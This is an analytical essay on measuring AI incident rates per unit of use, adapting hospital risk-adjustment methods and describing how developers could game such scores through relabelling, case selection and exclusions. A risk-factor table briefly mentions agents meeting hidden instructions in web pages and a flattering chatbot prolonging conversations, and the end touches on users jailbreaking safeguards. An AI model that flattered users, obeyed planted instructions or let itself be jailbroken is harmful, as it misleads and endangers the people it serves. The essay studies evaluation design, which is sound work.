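The broadest attempt to measure AI incidents against use comes from insurance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile for advanced AI. They built one index of incidents and another of use. For each index, they scaled every data series to equal 1 in 2023, where data existed, and then averaged the series.

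The incident index combines generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens, and companies' spending on API access, which lets other software use AI models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

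By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 19.6%, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years. The researchers tested this ratio by leaving out each series in turn. It ranged from 11.2%, without ChatGPT's user numbers, to 30.9%, without the AI Incident Database. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply in the other one, which relied on company disclosures with little data for 2023.

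That range is hard to reconcile with the method as described. Removing one of four series can raise a simple average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to about 5.0, but the paper reports 5.94. The researchers may have rescaled the indices to deal with missing 2023 data. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

Comparing individual series shows how much the choice of numerator and denominator matters:

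| | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incidents per dollar of API spending | 2023 to 2025 | about 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
| OpenAI moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message | 2024 to 2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

The first ratio's extra year to fall explains little of the gap. It fell to 8.7% of its starting value over two years, which is about 70% a year if the fall was steady, while the second ratio fell 12.5% in one year.

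Neither ratio measures safety well. The first divides incidents that mostly affect consumers by business spending, so a surge in corporate software projects could lower it even if nothing changed for consumers. The second counts harms that OpenAI prevented as well as harms that occurred, so it rises when the company gets better at detecting abuse and would fall considerably if the company stopped looking for it.

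Trout and colleagues also warn that token counts exaggerate use. Google runs AI on every search query, which adds a huge number of tokens for people who may not have wanted an AI answer. Reasoning models, which write out their workings before replying, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a small gain in quality. More efficient models lower the count, and companies count tokens differently. A developer that published incidents per token could therefore lower its rate by releasing a model that writes longer workings, even if its answers were the same.

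The researchers call their evidence directional, not definitive, because it consists of three annual data points and mixes lawsuits, bans and actual injuries. They also think part of the fall may come from users learning what AI does reliably. That would be a real gain in safety, but the developers would not have caused it.

### When more use is real progress

A growing denominator can reflect real progress if the new use replaces something more dangerous. If Waymo added 100 million miles at its current crash rate, its cars would have 67 more injury crashes. If those trips replaced human driving, the human drivers would have had about 377 by Waymo's estimate, so the city would have about 310 fewer injury crashes overall. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the added trips would prevent few or no crashes. Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting the harm that an AI system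 prevents by displacing other causes, but this is very hard for chatbots because nobody knows what most users would have done instead.

Growth in use can raise an incident rate even when it helps people. If a chatbot handled suicidal conversations well and more people in crisis turned to it, its incident rate could rise while deaths fell. The reverse happened with heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, where extra bypass operations went to healthier patients who gained little from them.

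An average rate therefore needs to be reported with total harm and the rate in each stratum. A regulator needs to know total harm to decide how many people need help or how urgently to act, and cannot learn it from a rate. The rate in each stratum is useful because adding ordinary queries cannot change it. In the example of Developer A, the rate on high-risk queries stays at 100 per million however many ordinary queries the company adds.

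Dilution can still happen inside a stratum if the company changes which conversations count as part of it. OpenAI reports that its safeguards and updated model cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65%. Adding coding questions could not produce that result, because they fall outside the category. But if a company's classifier began to include milder conversations, such as a student asking for help with an essay about suicide, the rate of bad answers in the category would fall even if the model's answers had not improved. To rule this out, the company could apply the old and new classifiers to the same sample of conversations and publish both results.

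The severity of incidents can also change. Trout and colleagues contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits that AI companies now face, and conclude that the worst incidents are becoming more costly even as incidents per use decline. If the rate fell by 80% but the average incident became six times as costly, the expected cost per use would rise by 20%.

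Trout and colleagues suggest tying insurance premiums to how much a customer uses AI, which would remove the reward for dilution. Suppose a developer has H incidents in N queries and adds M harmless ones. If the insurer multiplies the incident rate by the amount of use, the added queries cancel out, because H/(N + M) × (N + M) = H. An insurer that offered a discount for a low rate and ignored volume would reward developers for adding harmless queries.

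## How risk adjustment works

Publishing a separate rate for each stratum stops dilution from hiding a problem, but a chatbot could have hundreds of strata, and an insurer or customer may want one figure per developer. Risk adjustment produces that figure by estimating how many events an average provider would have had with the same cases and comparing the estimate with the actual number.

*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* gives a simple example. Suppose that across a country's hospitals, 3% of men aged 60 to 64 admitted with pneumonia die in hospital. If one hospital admits 200 such men, about 6 would die at the national rate. Adding up these figures for every kind of patient the hospital admits gives its expected deaths.

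Heart surgery has too many kinds of patient to calculate a useful death rate for each. New York's model for bypass operations in 2015 uses 12 risk factors. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 combinations for 8,356 operations, and most combinations would contain few patients or none.

### New York's calculation

New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains how the state gets around this. Hospitals send the department about 40 facts about each patient, such as age, kidney function and earlier heart operations. They also report whether the patient died in hospital, and the department checks death records for the 30 days after surgery. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

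log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a patient's predicted probability of death, the x's are the patient's risk factors, and the b's are the weights that best fit the records of all the state's patients. On the 2015 weights, a 60-year-old with a body surface area of 2 square metres and no other risk factors had a predicted risk of about 0.18%. For a 75-year-old of the same size with diabetes, narrowed leg arteries and kidney failure requiring dialysis, the predicted risk was about 7.5%.

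The remaining steps are simple arithmetic:

expected deaths E = Σ p, summed over the provider's patients

O/E = observed deaths / expected deaths

risk-adjusted death rate = O/E × statewide death rate

An O/E of 1 means the provider had as many deaths as an average provider would have had with those patients. Multiplying the ratio by the statewide death rate, which was 1.56% in 2015, gives a risk-adjusted death rate.

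| | Maimonides Medical Center | Buffalo General Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass operations | 255 | 474 |
| Deaths | 8 | 10 |
| Death rate | 3.14% | 2.11% |
| Expected death rate | 2.28% | 1.25% |
| O/E | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.14% | 2.62% |

Maimonides had the higher death rate, but it also had the sickest patients in the state by this measure, and after adjustment it ranks ahead of Buffalo General. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.92% to 4.22% for Maimonides and from 1.26% to 4.82% for Buffalo General, so either hospital could have been average.

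The model is good at ranking patients by risk, though far from perfect. In 83% of all possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died. The department does not trust it for patients in cardiogenic shock, because the data do not always show how ill they are. That is one reason its public reports exclude these patients. The exclusion removed 610 operations between 2013 and 2015, or 1% of the total.

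### Adjusting the two developers' rates

The same method works for Developers A and B from the earlier example, and with only two strata it doesn't need a regression. *Direct risk standardisation* explains that stratum rates and a regression give the same answer if both come from the pooled data and the regression includes every interaction between risk factors.

Suppose an average developer has 1.5 incidents per million ordinary queries and 125 per million high-risk ones. Developer A does better on both, with rates of 1 and 100, and Developer B does worse on both, with rates of 2 and 150.

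| Incidents per million queries | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10.9 | 3.48 |
| Expected | 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 125 = 13.85 | 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 125 = 2.74 |
| O/E | 0.79 | 1.27 |

Given the queries each received, A had 21% fewer incidents than an average developer would have had, and B had 27% more. A was therefore safer, although the crude rates made B look three times as safe as A.

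Adjustment also removes most of the reward for exposure selection. If A cut its high-risk share from 10% to 1%, its crude rate would fall by 82%, but its expected rate would fall by almost as much, so its O/E would only go from 0.79 to 0.73. Adding ordinary queries until the high-risk share reached 1% would have the same effect. A still gains a little because its rate is proportionally further below average on ordinary queries (1 against 1.5) than on high-risk ones (100 against 125), so a larger share of ordinary queries lowers its O/E.

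The reference rates also affect the result. New York calculates them from all its hospitals, none of which performed more than 6% of the bypass operations in 2015, but the AI industry has a few very large developers. If A and B were the only two, each with 10 million queries a month, A would handle 91% of all high-risk queries, and the pooled rate for those queries would be 105 per million, close to A's own. A's O/E would then be 0.92 instead of 0.79, because A would mostly be compared with itself.

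### Indirect and direct standardisation

Dividing observed by expected events is a form of indirect standardisation, which applies common reference rates to each provider's own case mix. Direct standardisation does the reverse, by applying each provider's own stratum rates to one common case mix. If that common mix has 5% high-risk queries, the results per million are

A: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

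B: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 150 = 9.4

Both methods rank A ahead of B. But A's directly standardised rate would stay at 5.95 however many high-risk queries A turned away, as long as it answered enough of them for an analyst to measure its incident rate on those queries. A developer therefore can't improve its directly standardised rate by shifting use between strata.

Indirect standardisation can also give different scores to equally safe systems. Suppose Developers C and D both have 2 incidents per million ordinary queries and 100 per million high-risk ones, and differ only in how many high-risk queries they receive.

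| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries that are high-risk | 10% | 1% |
| Observed incidents per million | 11.8 | 2.98 |
| Expected incidents per million | 13.85 | 2.74 |
| O/E | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Directly standardised rate | 6.9 | 6.9 |

C appears to be 15% better than average and D 9% worse, although a customer with any given question would be equally safe with either. Both are worse than average on ordinary queries and better than average on high-risk ones. An O/E ratio averages a provider's performance across strata, weighting each stratum by its share of the provider's expected incidents. High-risk queries supply 90% of C's expected incidents but only 46% of D's, so good performance on them improves C's ratio more.

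This is why statisticians warn against using O/E ratios to compare two providers directly. *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes* (Shahian and Normand, 2008) examined 4,393 bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. It checked whether the hospitals' patients were similar enough to compare by using propensity scores, which here estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics was to be treated at one hospital instead of another. Each hospital's patients overlapped enough with those of all the others combined that it was reasonable to compare the hospital with the state as a whole, but some pairs of hospitals did not overlap enough to be compared with each other.

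Even the New York State Department of Health misdescribes its risk-adjusted rate, calling it the best estimate of what a hospital's death rate would have been with the statewide mix of patients. That describes direct standardisation, but the department uses indirect standardisation. The two methods give the same rate only if a hospital is better or worse than average by the same proportion for every kind of patient.

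Report cards use the indirect method anyway because it works better with small strata. If Developer B has 10 million queries a month, about 100,000 are high-risk, and they cause about 15 incidents. Under direct standardisation to a mix with 5% high-risk queries, those 15 incidents account for 80% of B's standardised rate. Five more high-risk incidents by chance would raise that rate by 27% but B's O/E by only 14%.

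A developer that refused every high-risk query would have no high-risk incident rate to standardise. An analyst could still calculate its O/E, but it would cover only ordinary queries. The analyst could avoid this by giving every model the same recorded queries, which amounts to direct standardisation without waiting for users to ask them.

### Shrinking the results of small providers

The confidence intervals for New York's smaller hospitals are very wide. University Hospital Upstate had one death in 31 operations, which gave it an adjusted rate of 4.75% and an interval from 0.06% to 26.44%. Montefiore's Moses campus had no deaths in 176 operations, but the upper end of its interval was 2.61%, well above the state average. Only one of the 38 hospitals differed significantly from the average: University Hospital Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died.

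Normand and Shahian (2007) make the same point in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* with figures from Massachusetts, where the average death rate was 2.19%. At that rate, a hospital with 26 operations has a 56% chance of having no deaths, and one with 80 has a 17% chance. A record of no deaths at a small hospital is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

Their preferred solution is a hierarchical model, which estimates all the hospitals together instead of one at a time. It gives each hospital i its own starting level of risk, aᵢ, in place of the single b₀ in New York's regression:

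log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The model assumes that the aᵢ are spread around an average μ in a bell curve, and estimates the width of that curve from the data. The adjusted rate becomes

(Σ p calculated with aᵢ / Σ p calculated with μ) × overall death rate

The top line replaces the observed deaths with a prediction that relies partly on the hospital's own record and partly on the average for all hospitals. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results towards the middle. In its simplest form,

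estimate = w × (provider's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate)

w = V / (V + v/n)

where V is how much true rates vary between providers, v is the variance of the outcome for a single case, and n is the number of cases. A provider with few cases gets a small w, so its estimate stays close to the average.

Suppose that the average death rate is 2%, that hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that 4% of one hospital's patients died. Its estimated death rate would be 2.1% if it had 50 patients, 2.8% if it had 500, and 3.7% if it had 5,000.

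Shrinkage makes small providers less likely to be flagged because of bad luck, but it can also hide poor performance. At one Massachusetts hospital, 15 of 419 patients died, or 3.58%. The hierarchical model gave it an adjusted rate of 2.58%, with an interval that included the state average. Normand and Shahian point out that an unusually bad hospital can widen the estimated spread between hospitals, making its own result look less unusual. When they left this hospital out and used the other 12 to predict its deaths, the probability of a result that extreme was about 1%. There are only a few large AI developers, so one bad record could distort the estimated spread even more. Repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn would be a sensible check.

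### Funnel plots and rare events

A funnel plot shows the effect of luck without changing anybody's score. It is a chart with expected events along the bottom and O/E up the side. The analyst draws limits above and below 1, within which about 95% of average providers should fall, at roughly

1 ± 1.96 / √E

The limits narrow as expected events increase, which gives the funnel its shape.

| Expected events | Range that luck could explain |
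|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

With 10 million queries a month each, Developer A would have 138.5 expected incidents and Developer B about 27. A's O/E of 0.79 is just below its range of 0.83 to 1.17, so one month is enough to suggest that A is better than average. B's 1.27 is well inside its range of 0.63 to 1.37. Because B has so few high-risk queries, its poor record would take about two months to stand out. A developer that turns away risky use therefore makes its remaining faults harder to detect, whether or not it means to.

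These limits assume that incidents happen independently, which is less plausible for AI than for surgery. One faulty update could cause the same harm to thousands of users in an afternoon. If incidents cluster, the true limits are wider. An analyst who compares many providers will also find some outside the limits by chance, such as about two in a group of 38 average hospitals.

Very rare events may not appear in a sample at all. If an event happens at a rate of p per use, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. An analyst would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing an incident that happens 100 times per million, and about 3 million queries for one that happens once per million. By the same rule, a developer with no incidents in a million uses can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per million.

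It takes much more data to show that two developers differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each developer needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

uses, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. Telling A's 100 incidents per million high-risk queries from B's 150 would take about 784,000 such queries each. B receives 100,000 a month, so this would take nearly eight months, and B might have replaced its model by then.

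Hospitals change over time too, so Chandra, Dalton and Staiger (2023), in *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?*, give less weight to a hospital's results from more distant years. The same method could combine the records of successive AI models, but a new model may differ from its predecessor far more than a hospital changes in a year.

### Testing adjusted scores against real outcomes

An adjusted score could still reflect patients' health more than hospitals' quality, since the adjustment covers only recorded risk factors. To test for this, researchers need patients who change hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

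Chandra and colleagues used hospital closures to test whether differences in adjusted death rates reflect real differences between hospitals. Their data covered about 30 million Medicare admissions between 1992 and 2015 for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia or hip fracture, and 754 hospitals that closed or stopped providing ordinary acute care. When a hospital closes, its patients have to go elsewhere, so deaths in the area should fall if the hospital was truly worse than its neighbours and rise if it was better.

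The researchers predicted how much each closure would change the area's death rate by multiplying the closing hospital's share of local patients by the gap between its adjusted death rate and that of the remaining hospitals. If a hospital treated a typical 17% of an area's patients and its death rate was 5 percentage points higher than its neighbours', its closure should lower the area's death rate by 0.85 points. To avoid circular reasoning, they estimated hospitals' quality without data from the year of the closure or the years on either side.

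Actual changes in death and readmission rates were about 93% as large as predicted, and the difference from 100% was not statistically significant. Changes in costs and length of stay were only about 60% as large as predicted. Unadjusted death rates also predicted the right direction, but they overstated the differences between hospitals by 40%, while adjusted rates overstated them by about 7%.

A closure could affect patients in other ways, for example by making them travel further in an emergency. But for 95% of the affected areas, the distance to the nearest hospital grew by less than 4 miles, and adjusting for distance barely changed the results. The recorded characteristics of local patients did not shift in a way that would explain the changes either.

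*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) used ambulance assignments to compare similar patients who went to different hospitals. In many American cities, several ambulance companies serve the same neighbourhood, and the one that answers a call depends on a rota or on who is free. The companies tend to favour different hospitals, so two similar neighbours can end up in different ones by chance. The researchers studied 546,700 Medicare patients with emergencies such as strokes and broken hips. For each patient, they calculated the average published score of the hospitals where the patient's ambulance company took its other patients. They then compared people from the same postal area whose ambulance companies had different averages.

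Going to a hospital with a published death rate about 2.6 percentage points higher raised a patient's chance of dying within 30 days by 2.1 points, from an average of 17%. The uncertainty range for that increase is about 0.5 to 3.7 points, so the study shows that the published rates are informative but not how accurate they are. A simple comparison that ignored how patients reached each hospital gave an effect of 1.1 points. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that better hospitals attract patients who are sicker in ways the data do not show, which would make those hospitals look worse than they are.

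Both studies are encouraging, but they tested adjustment under fairly easy conditions. Nearly all the patients had emergencies, so hospitals had little choice about whom to accept. Most of the closures (520 of 754) also happened between 1994 and 2004. Medicare stopped publishing hospital death rates in 1994 and did not resume until 2008, so hospitals had less reason to manage these figures during those years. Neither study shows how accurate adjusted scores would be if providers chose their cases to improve them.

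AI developers' case mixes may also differ more than hospitals' do. In New York in 2015, the highest expected death rate among hospitals was less than three times the lowest. Developer A's expected incident rate is five times B's, and a company that sells only to software firms could differ even more from one that offers companionship. The larger the difference, the more a comparison depends on getting the adjustment right.

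AI companies could run similar tests. When a company retires a model, its users have to move to another one, as patients do when a hospital closes. If the new model has a lower adjusted incident rate, incidents among those users should fall by about the predicted amount. A company could also assign users to models at random, which would be better evidence than either hospital study.

### Risk factors for queries and agent tasks

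Waymo's benchmark is already a form of indirect standardisation, with location as the risk factor. Some of the data needed to do the same for chatbots exist. Rates of disempowerment potential in Claude conversations varied widely between topics, so topic is an obvious candidate for the risk factor. But those rates come from one company's assistant, so they cannot show what rate an average developer would have had with the same conversations.

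The table suggests features that an analyst could try. Most are untested as risk factors, and the last column gives a reason for caution.

| Possible risk factor | Why it might predict harm | Can the system or developer influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the first message | Rates differ widely between topics | Somewhat, since users learn what a chatbot is willing to discuss |
| Signs of distress in the first message | A bad answer could do more damage | Yes, if earlier conversations made the user worse |
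| User's age | Teenagers may be more vulnerable | No, but the developer may have to estimate it |
| Length of the conversation | Problems may build up over many messages | Yes, a flattering chatbot can prolong it |
| Agent's permission to delete files, send messages or spend money | Mistakes are harder to undo | Yes, the developer often sets the default |
| Agent's access to live systems instead of a test copy | Mistakes affect real people | Partly, through the product's design |
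| Web pages or emails from strangers in the task | They may contain hidden instructions to the agent | Partly, since the agent may choose what to open |
| Number of steps in an agent's task | Each step is a chance to go wrong | Yes, the agent decides how many to take |

The last column matters because adjusting for something the provider caused hides the harm. Normand and Shahian give the example of pneumonia, which makes surgery riskier if the patient already has it but can also result from poor care afterwards. If the model counts both cases as risk factors, the hospital gets credit for treating a riskier patient even when its own care caused the pneumonia. New York therefore uses only conditions present before the operation.

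For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to adjust only for what was known when the user sent the first message. For an agent, it would be to adjust only for the task and permissions it had at the start. This is still not completely safe, because a user's first message may reflect months of earlier conversations with the same chatbot. Starting permissions may also reflect the developer's choices. It is fair to adjust for an agent's access to a payment system if the customer insisted on it, but if the developer switches on that access by default, the extra risk is part of the product.

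Some features predict harm but should stay out of the risk-adjustment model. Medicare leaves race and income out of its adjustment so that a hospital that treats poor patients badly does not get a higher expected death count as a result. Normand and Shahian mention that adjusting for ethnicity could mask poor care, such as a hospital's lack of translators. Similarly, if an AI model handles crises badly in Swahili because its developer didn't train it properly, the developer should not get a higher expected incident rate for Swahili conversations. It would be better to publish results for each language separately.

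A useful model might not need many of these features. Normand and Shahian cite several studies in which a few core variables provided much of the predictive power. They also report that models built from billing records improved significantly when researchers added a few clinical measurements, such as how strongly the heart was pumping. A chatbot conversation's topic label is more like a billing code than a clinical measurement, because the label "relationships" may cover both a forgotten birthday and a violent partner.

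## How risk adjustment fails and can be gamed

Risk adjustment relies on records of how risky each case was, and the provider being assessed usually writes those records. If a hospital records more illness in its patients, its expected deaths rise and its O/E ratio falls, even if the same number of patients die. Health economists call it upcoding when a provider records cases as riskier than they are.

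### Upcoding

New York's bypass patients appeared to become much sicker soon after the state began scoring hospitals. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of patients with recorded chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991. They estimated that changes in recording could explain about 40% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate. Some hospitals may have begun to record illnesses they had previously left out, which would make the records more accurate but also exaggerate the fall in the adjusted death rate.

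Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who were part of the state's programme, reported that auditors had compared samples of the hospitals' data with patients' medical records and each time found no statistically significant difference in expected mortality. But the auditors did this in 1989 and every year from 1992, and not in 1990 or 1991, when recorded illness was rising. A check against medical records would also miss cases where a doctor overstated the patient's illness in the record itself.

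Something similar may have happened in England, where hospitals' standardised mortality ratios (O/E multiplied by 100) fell for several years while hospital deaths barely changed, from 225,439 in 2004–05 to 222,738 in 2008–09. Robinson (2010), in *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*, attributes the falling ratios to a rise in expected deaths, which he thinks came from clinical coding rather than sicker patients. However, Robinson worked for a company with a competing measure, and a steady number of deaths could still be an improvement if hospitals were treating more people.

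Comparisons between hospitals become unfair when some record more illness than others. If every hospital records more at the same pace, comparisons are still fair, because the model's reference rates come from everyone's records. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes a graph in which an English hospital that recorded 2.5 conditions per patient would have a ratio about 15 to 20 points higher than one that recorded 5.5 to 6. Coding may not explain the whole gap, because the points on the graph are widely scattered and well-run hospitals may both keep better records and give better care.

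According to Digital Health, the mortality ratio at the hospital trust in Bolton fell because many more patients had high-risk diagnoses on their records, not because fewer people died. By 2011–12 the trust's coding of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, was so unusual that comparisons with other hospitals no longer meant much. We cannot tell from the figures whether anyone intended this.

The clearest evidence that incentives affect coding comes from Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers more to cover older Americans with more serious diagnoses. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) estimates that members' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments. If a hospital inflated its expected deaths by that much, its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) would fall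 by about 6% to 14%.

An AI developer could gain far more, because the gap in risk between its strata may be much larger. Suppose Developer B, from the earlier examples, relabels 1% of all its queries from ordinary to high-risk, and nothing else changes.

| | Correct labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries labelled high-risk | 1% | 2% |
| Observed incidents per million queries | 3.48 | 3.48 |
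| Expected incidents per million queries | 2.74 | 3.97 |
| O/E | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Incidents per million queries labelled high-risk | 150 | 76 |
| Directly standardised rate | 9.4 | 5.7 |

B goes from 27% worse than average to 12% better. Direct standardisation protects against shifts in case mix, but it does not correct for this relabelling, which adds queries to the high-risk stratum with almost no incidents and so lowers that stratum's rate. B's standardised rate is now slightly lower than Developer A's 5.95, and its published rate on high-risk queries is lower than A's 100, although B is more dangerous than A on both kinds of query.

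B could get this result without lying. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary queries would have almost exactly this effect, and most engineers would consider that error rate respectable. A developer might even loosen its classifier for a good reason, such as catching more people in distress. The advantage would disappear if every developer used the same classifier, because the reference rate for "high-risk" queries would then fall too.

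No AI developer is known to have upcoded its queries to improve a score, but a developer that builds the classifier would find it easier than a hospital does. A hospital needs many doctors and clerks to change how they describe each patient, whereas a developer can relabel millions of queries by moving one threshold, and can check how each setting would affect its score before choosing one. Geruso and Layton found that coding became more intense as insurers became more integrated with the providers who record the diagnoses, and a company that runs the chatbot, labels the conversations and calculates the score is almost completely integrated.

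However, outsiders can check an AI developer's risk labels more easily than a hospital's. A hospital auditor can read a patient's notes but can't examine the patient as he was on the day of admission. A stored conversation contains most of the information the developer's classifier had, so an outsider can label it again. After B's relabelling, about half of its "high-risk" queries are ordinary, and a reviewer who read a random sample of 100 would notice. This check works only if the developer keeps the conversations and lets the reviewer see them. Some harm may also depend on facts about the user that aren't in the transcript.

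Geruso suggests giving less weight in the risk-adjustment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, according to UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). For a chatbot, that might mean giving less weight to "signs of distress" than to a verified age. But the formula would then only partly adjust for real differences in distress, so developers would again have a reason to turn distressed people away.

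### Choosing cases within a risk group

Even with honest labels, a provider can gain by selecting cases based on risk factors that the risk-adjustment model omits. Surgeons, for example, could avoid patients whose frailty they noticed but the data did not show. Medicare Advantage let economists study what happens when a risk-adjustment model improves.

Before 2004, Medicare paid these insurers mainly according to members' age and other basic characteristics, so healthy people were the most profitable. It then began to phase in a formula that used diagnoses. In *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) found that insurers began to enrol people with higher risk scores, as the government had hoped, but that these people cost less than others with the same scores. Costs vary more among people with serious diagnoses, which makes it easier for insurers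 to find members who cost less than the formula predicts. The researchers found no evidence that the new formula reduced overpayments on balance. Newhouse and colleagues (2012), however, concluded that the formula, together with limits on how often people could switch plans, had largely succeeded in reducing selection.

Adjusting only for topic would leave AI developers a lot of room for this kind of gaming. Suppose a tenth of Developer A's high-risk queries come from people in immediate danger and lead to 550 incidents per million queries, while the rest lead to 50 per million, for an average of 100. The risk model puts all these queries in one stratum, with an expected rate of 125 per million. If A refuses only the people in immediate danger, who send 1% of its queries, its O/E falls from 0.79 to 0.43. In the earlier example, A had to refuse about nine tenths of all its high-risk queries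 to lower its O/E from 0.79 to 0.73.

Adjusting for broad categories reduces the reward for avoiding a whole subject, but developers still gain a lot by avoiding the worst cases within it, which involve the people most likely to need help.

A developer could also attract mild cases. If B gained 100,000 queries a month from students writing essays about suicide, and these were no riskier than its ordinary queries, its O/E would fall to 0.88, the same as after the relabelling. An outsider who checked the labels would find them all correct, because the essays are about suicide. The only remedy is a finer risk model, which needs more data and has more labels that the developer could get wrong.

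### Leaving out the hardest cases

A report card can also leave out patients for whom the risk model is unreliable, as New York has done since 2006 with angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock. Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* puts the death rate at about 0.6% for planned angioplasty and more than 40% for patients in shock, so doctors had reason to worry that treating patients in shock would raise their reported death rates.

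The exclusion seemed to work, since angioplasty for these patients then increased faster in New York than elsewhere. Their adjusted risk of dying in hospital also fell by 24%, compared with 9% in four other states, according to Healio's report on the study by McCabe and colleagues.

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, make that look less certain. They matched New York patients with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public reporting. From 2002–2005 to the period starting in 2008, the share of patients given angioplasty rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York and from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan. The gap widened from about 10 percentage points to 17, whereas it should have narrowed if the exclusion had a lasting effect. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave broadly similar results. McCabe and colleagues' result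 deserves more weight because they had about 46,000 patients, against 2,126 in the matched sample. The two studies agree only that New York still treated a smaller share of these patients than other states did.

Changes in how doctors classified patients could also explain the improvement in New York. After 2006, a doctor who recorded a borderline patient as being in shock could keep a possible death out of the public figures. If milder cases moved into the shock group, its treatment rate would rise and its death rate would fall without any change in care. Zimmet describes a hint of this in Bangalore and colleagues' data. Right heart catheterisation, a test that is one way to prove a patient qualifies for the exclusion, became more common among patients with shock while it became rarer among heart attack patients in general. Surgeons may have used the same tactic earlier. The medical blog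 KevinMD (2005) quotes a report that some made hard cases appear so difficult that they fell outside the state's reporting system, though this evidence is anecdotal.

A strict definition of shock limits such relabelling, but it leaves doctors unsure whether a very sick patient will qualify. Three cardiologists quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients* accepted the need for stringent criteria to prevent gaming, but thought the exclusion might not go far enough. A second exclusion, for some patients with cardiac arrest and coma, began in 2010 and had no visible effect. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, found that heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than those in other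 states before the change and 18% less likely after it. Chance could easily explain the drop from 21% to 18%.

Doctors' fears may have been somewhat exaggerated. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes a comparison of New York's ratings with and without these patients, in which the two sets of doctors' scores were almost perfectly correlated. However, the choice of exclusion rule could still matter a great deal to individual doctors. When the researchers compared two rules for excluding shock, 10% to 15% of the doctors who were outliers under one rule were not outliers under the other.

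England's best-known hospital mortality ratio raised a hospital's expected deaths for patients with a palliative care code. This was fair to hospitals that cared for many people at the end of life, but it also meant that a hospital could lower its ratio by using the code more often. The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’* reports that the share of hospital deaths in England with a palliative care code rose from 3.3% in 2006–07 to 16.4% in 2012–13. The trust that runs Lister Hospital had the highest share in the country, 43.5%, but denied hiding poor care.

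Brian Jarman, who helped create the ratio, was more suspicious of three trusts in the West Midlands. According to HSJ, he told a public inquiry that such a sudden rise would make sense only if they had become "terminal care hospitals overnight". He said they were in effect removing deaths from the figures.

The government's own indicator, introduced in 2011, adjusts for age, deprivation and other illnesses. Hawkes's *Government uses new method to judge performance of hospitals* describes it as partly an attempt to prevent gaming. The indicator doesn't adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently, according to NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026). Readers instead see each trust's share of palliative patients alongside its score. A hospital where many people come to die will look worse than it should, but it can't improve its score by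 recording more patients as palliative.

AI developers would probably ask for exclusions too, and some requests would be reasonable. A developer might want to leave out conversations in which the user deliberately defeated its safeguards (jailbreaking). But if Developer A searched for jailbreaks only after incidents and found them in 20% of cases, it would remove those cases from its observed incidents while harmless jailbreaks stayed in its expected total. Its O/E would fall from 0.79 to 0.63. A fair rule would have to apply to every conversation and use only what was known before the outcome.

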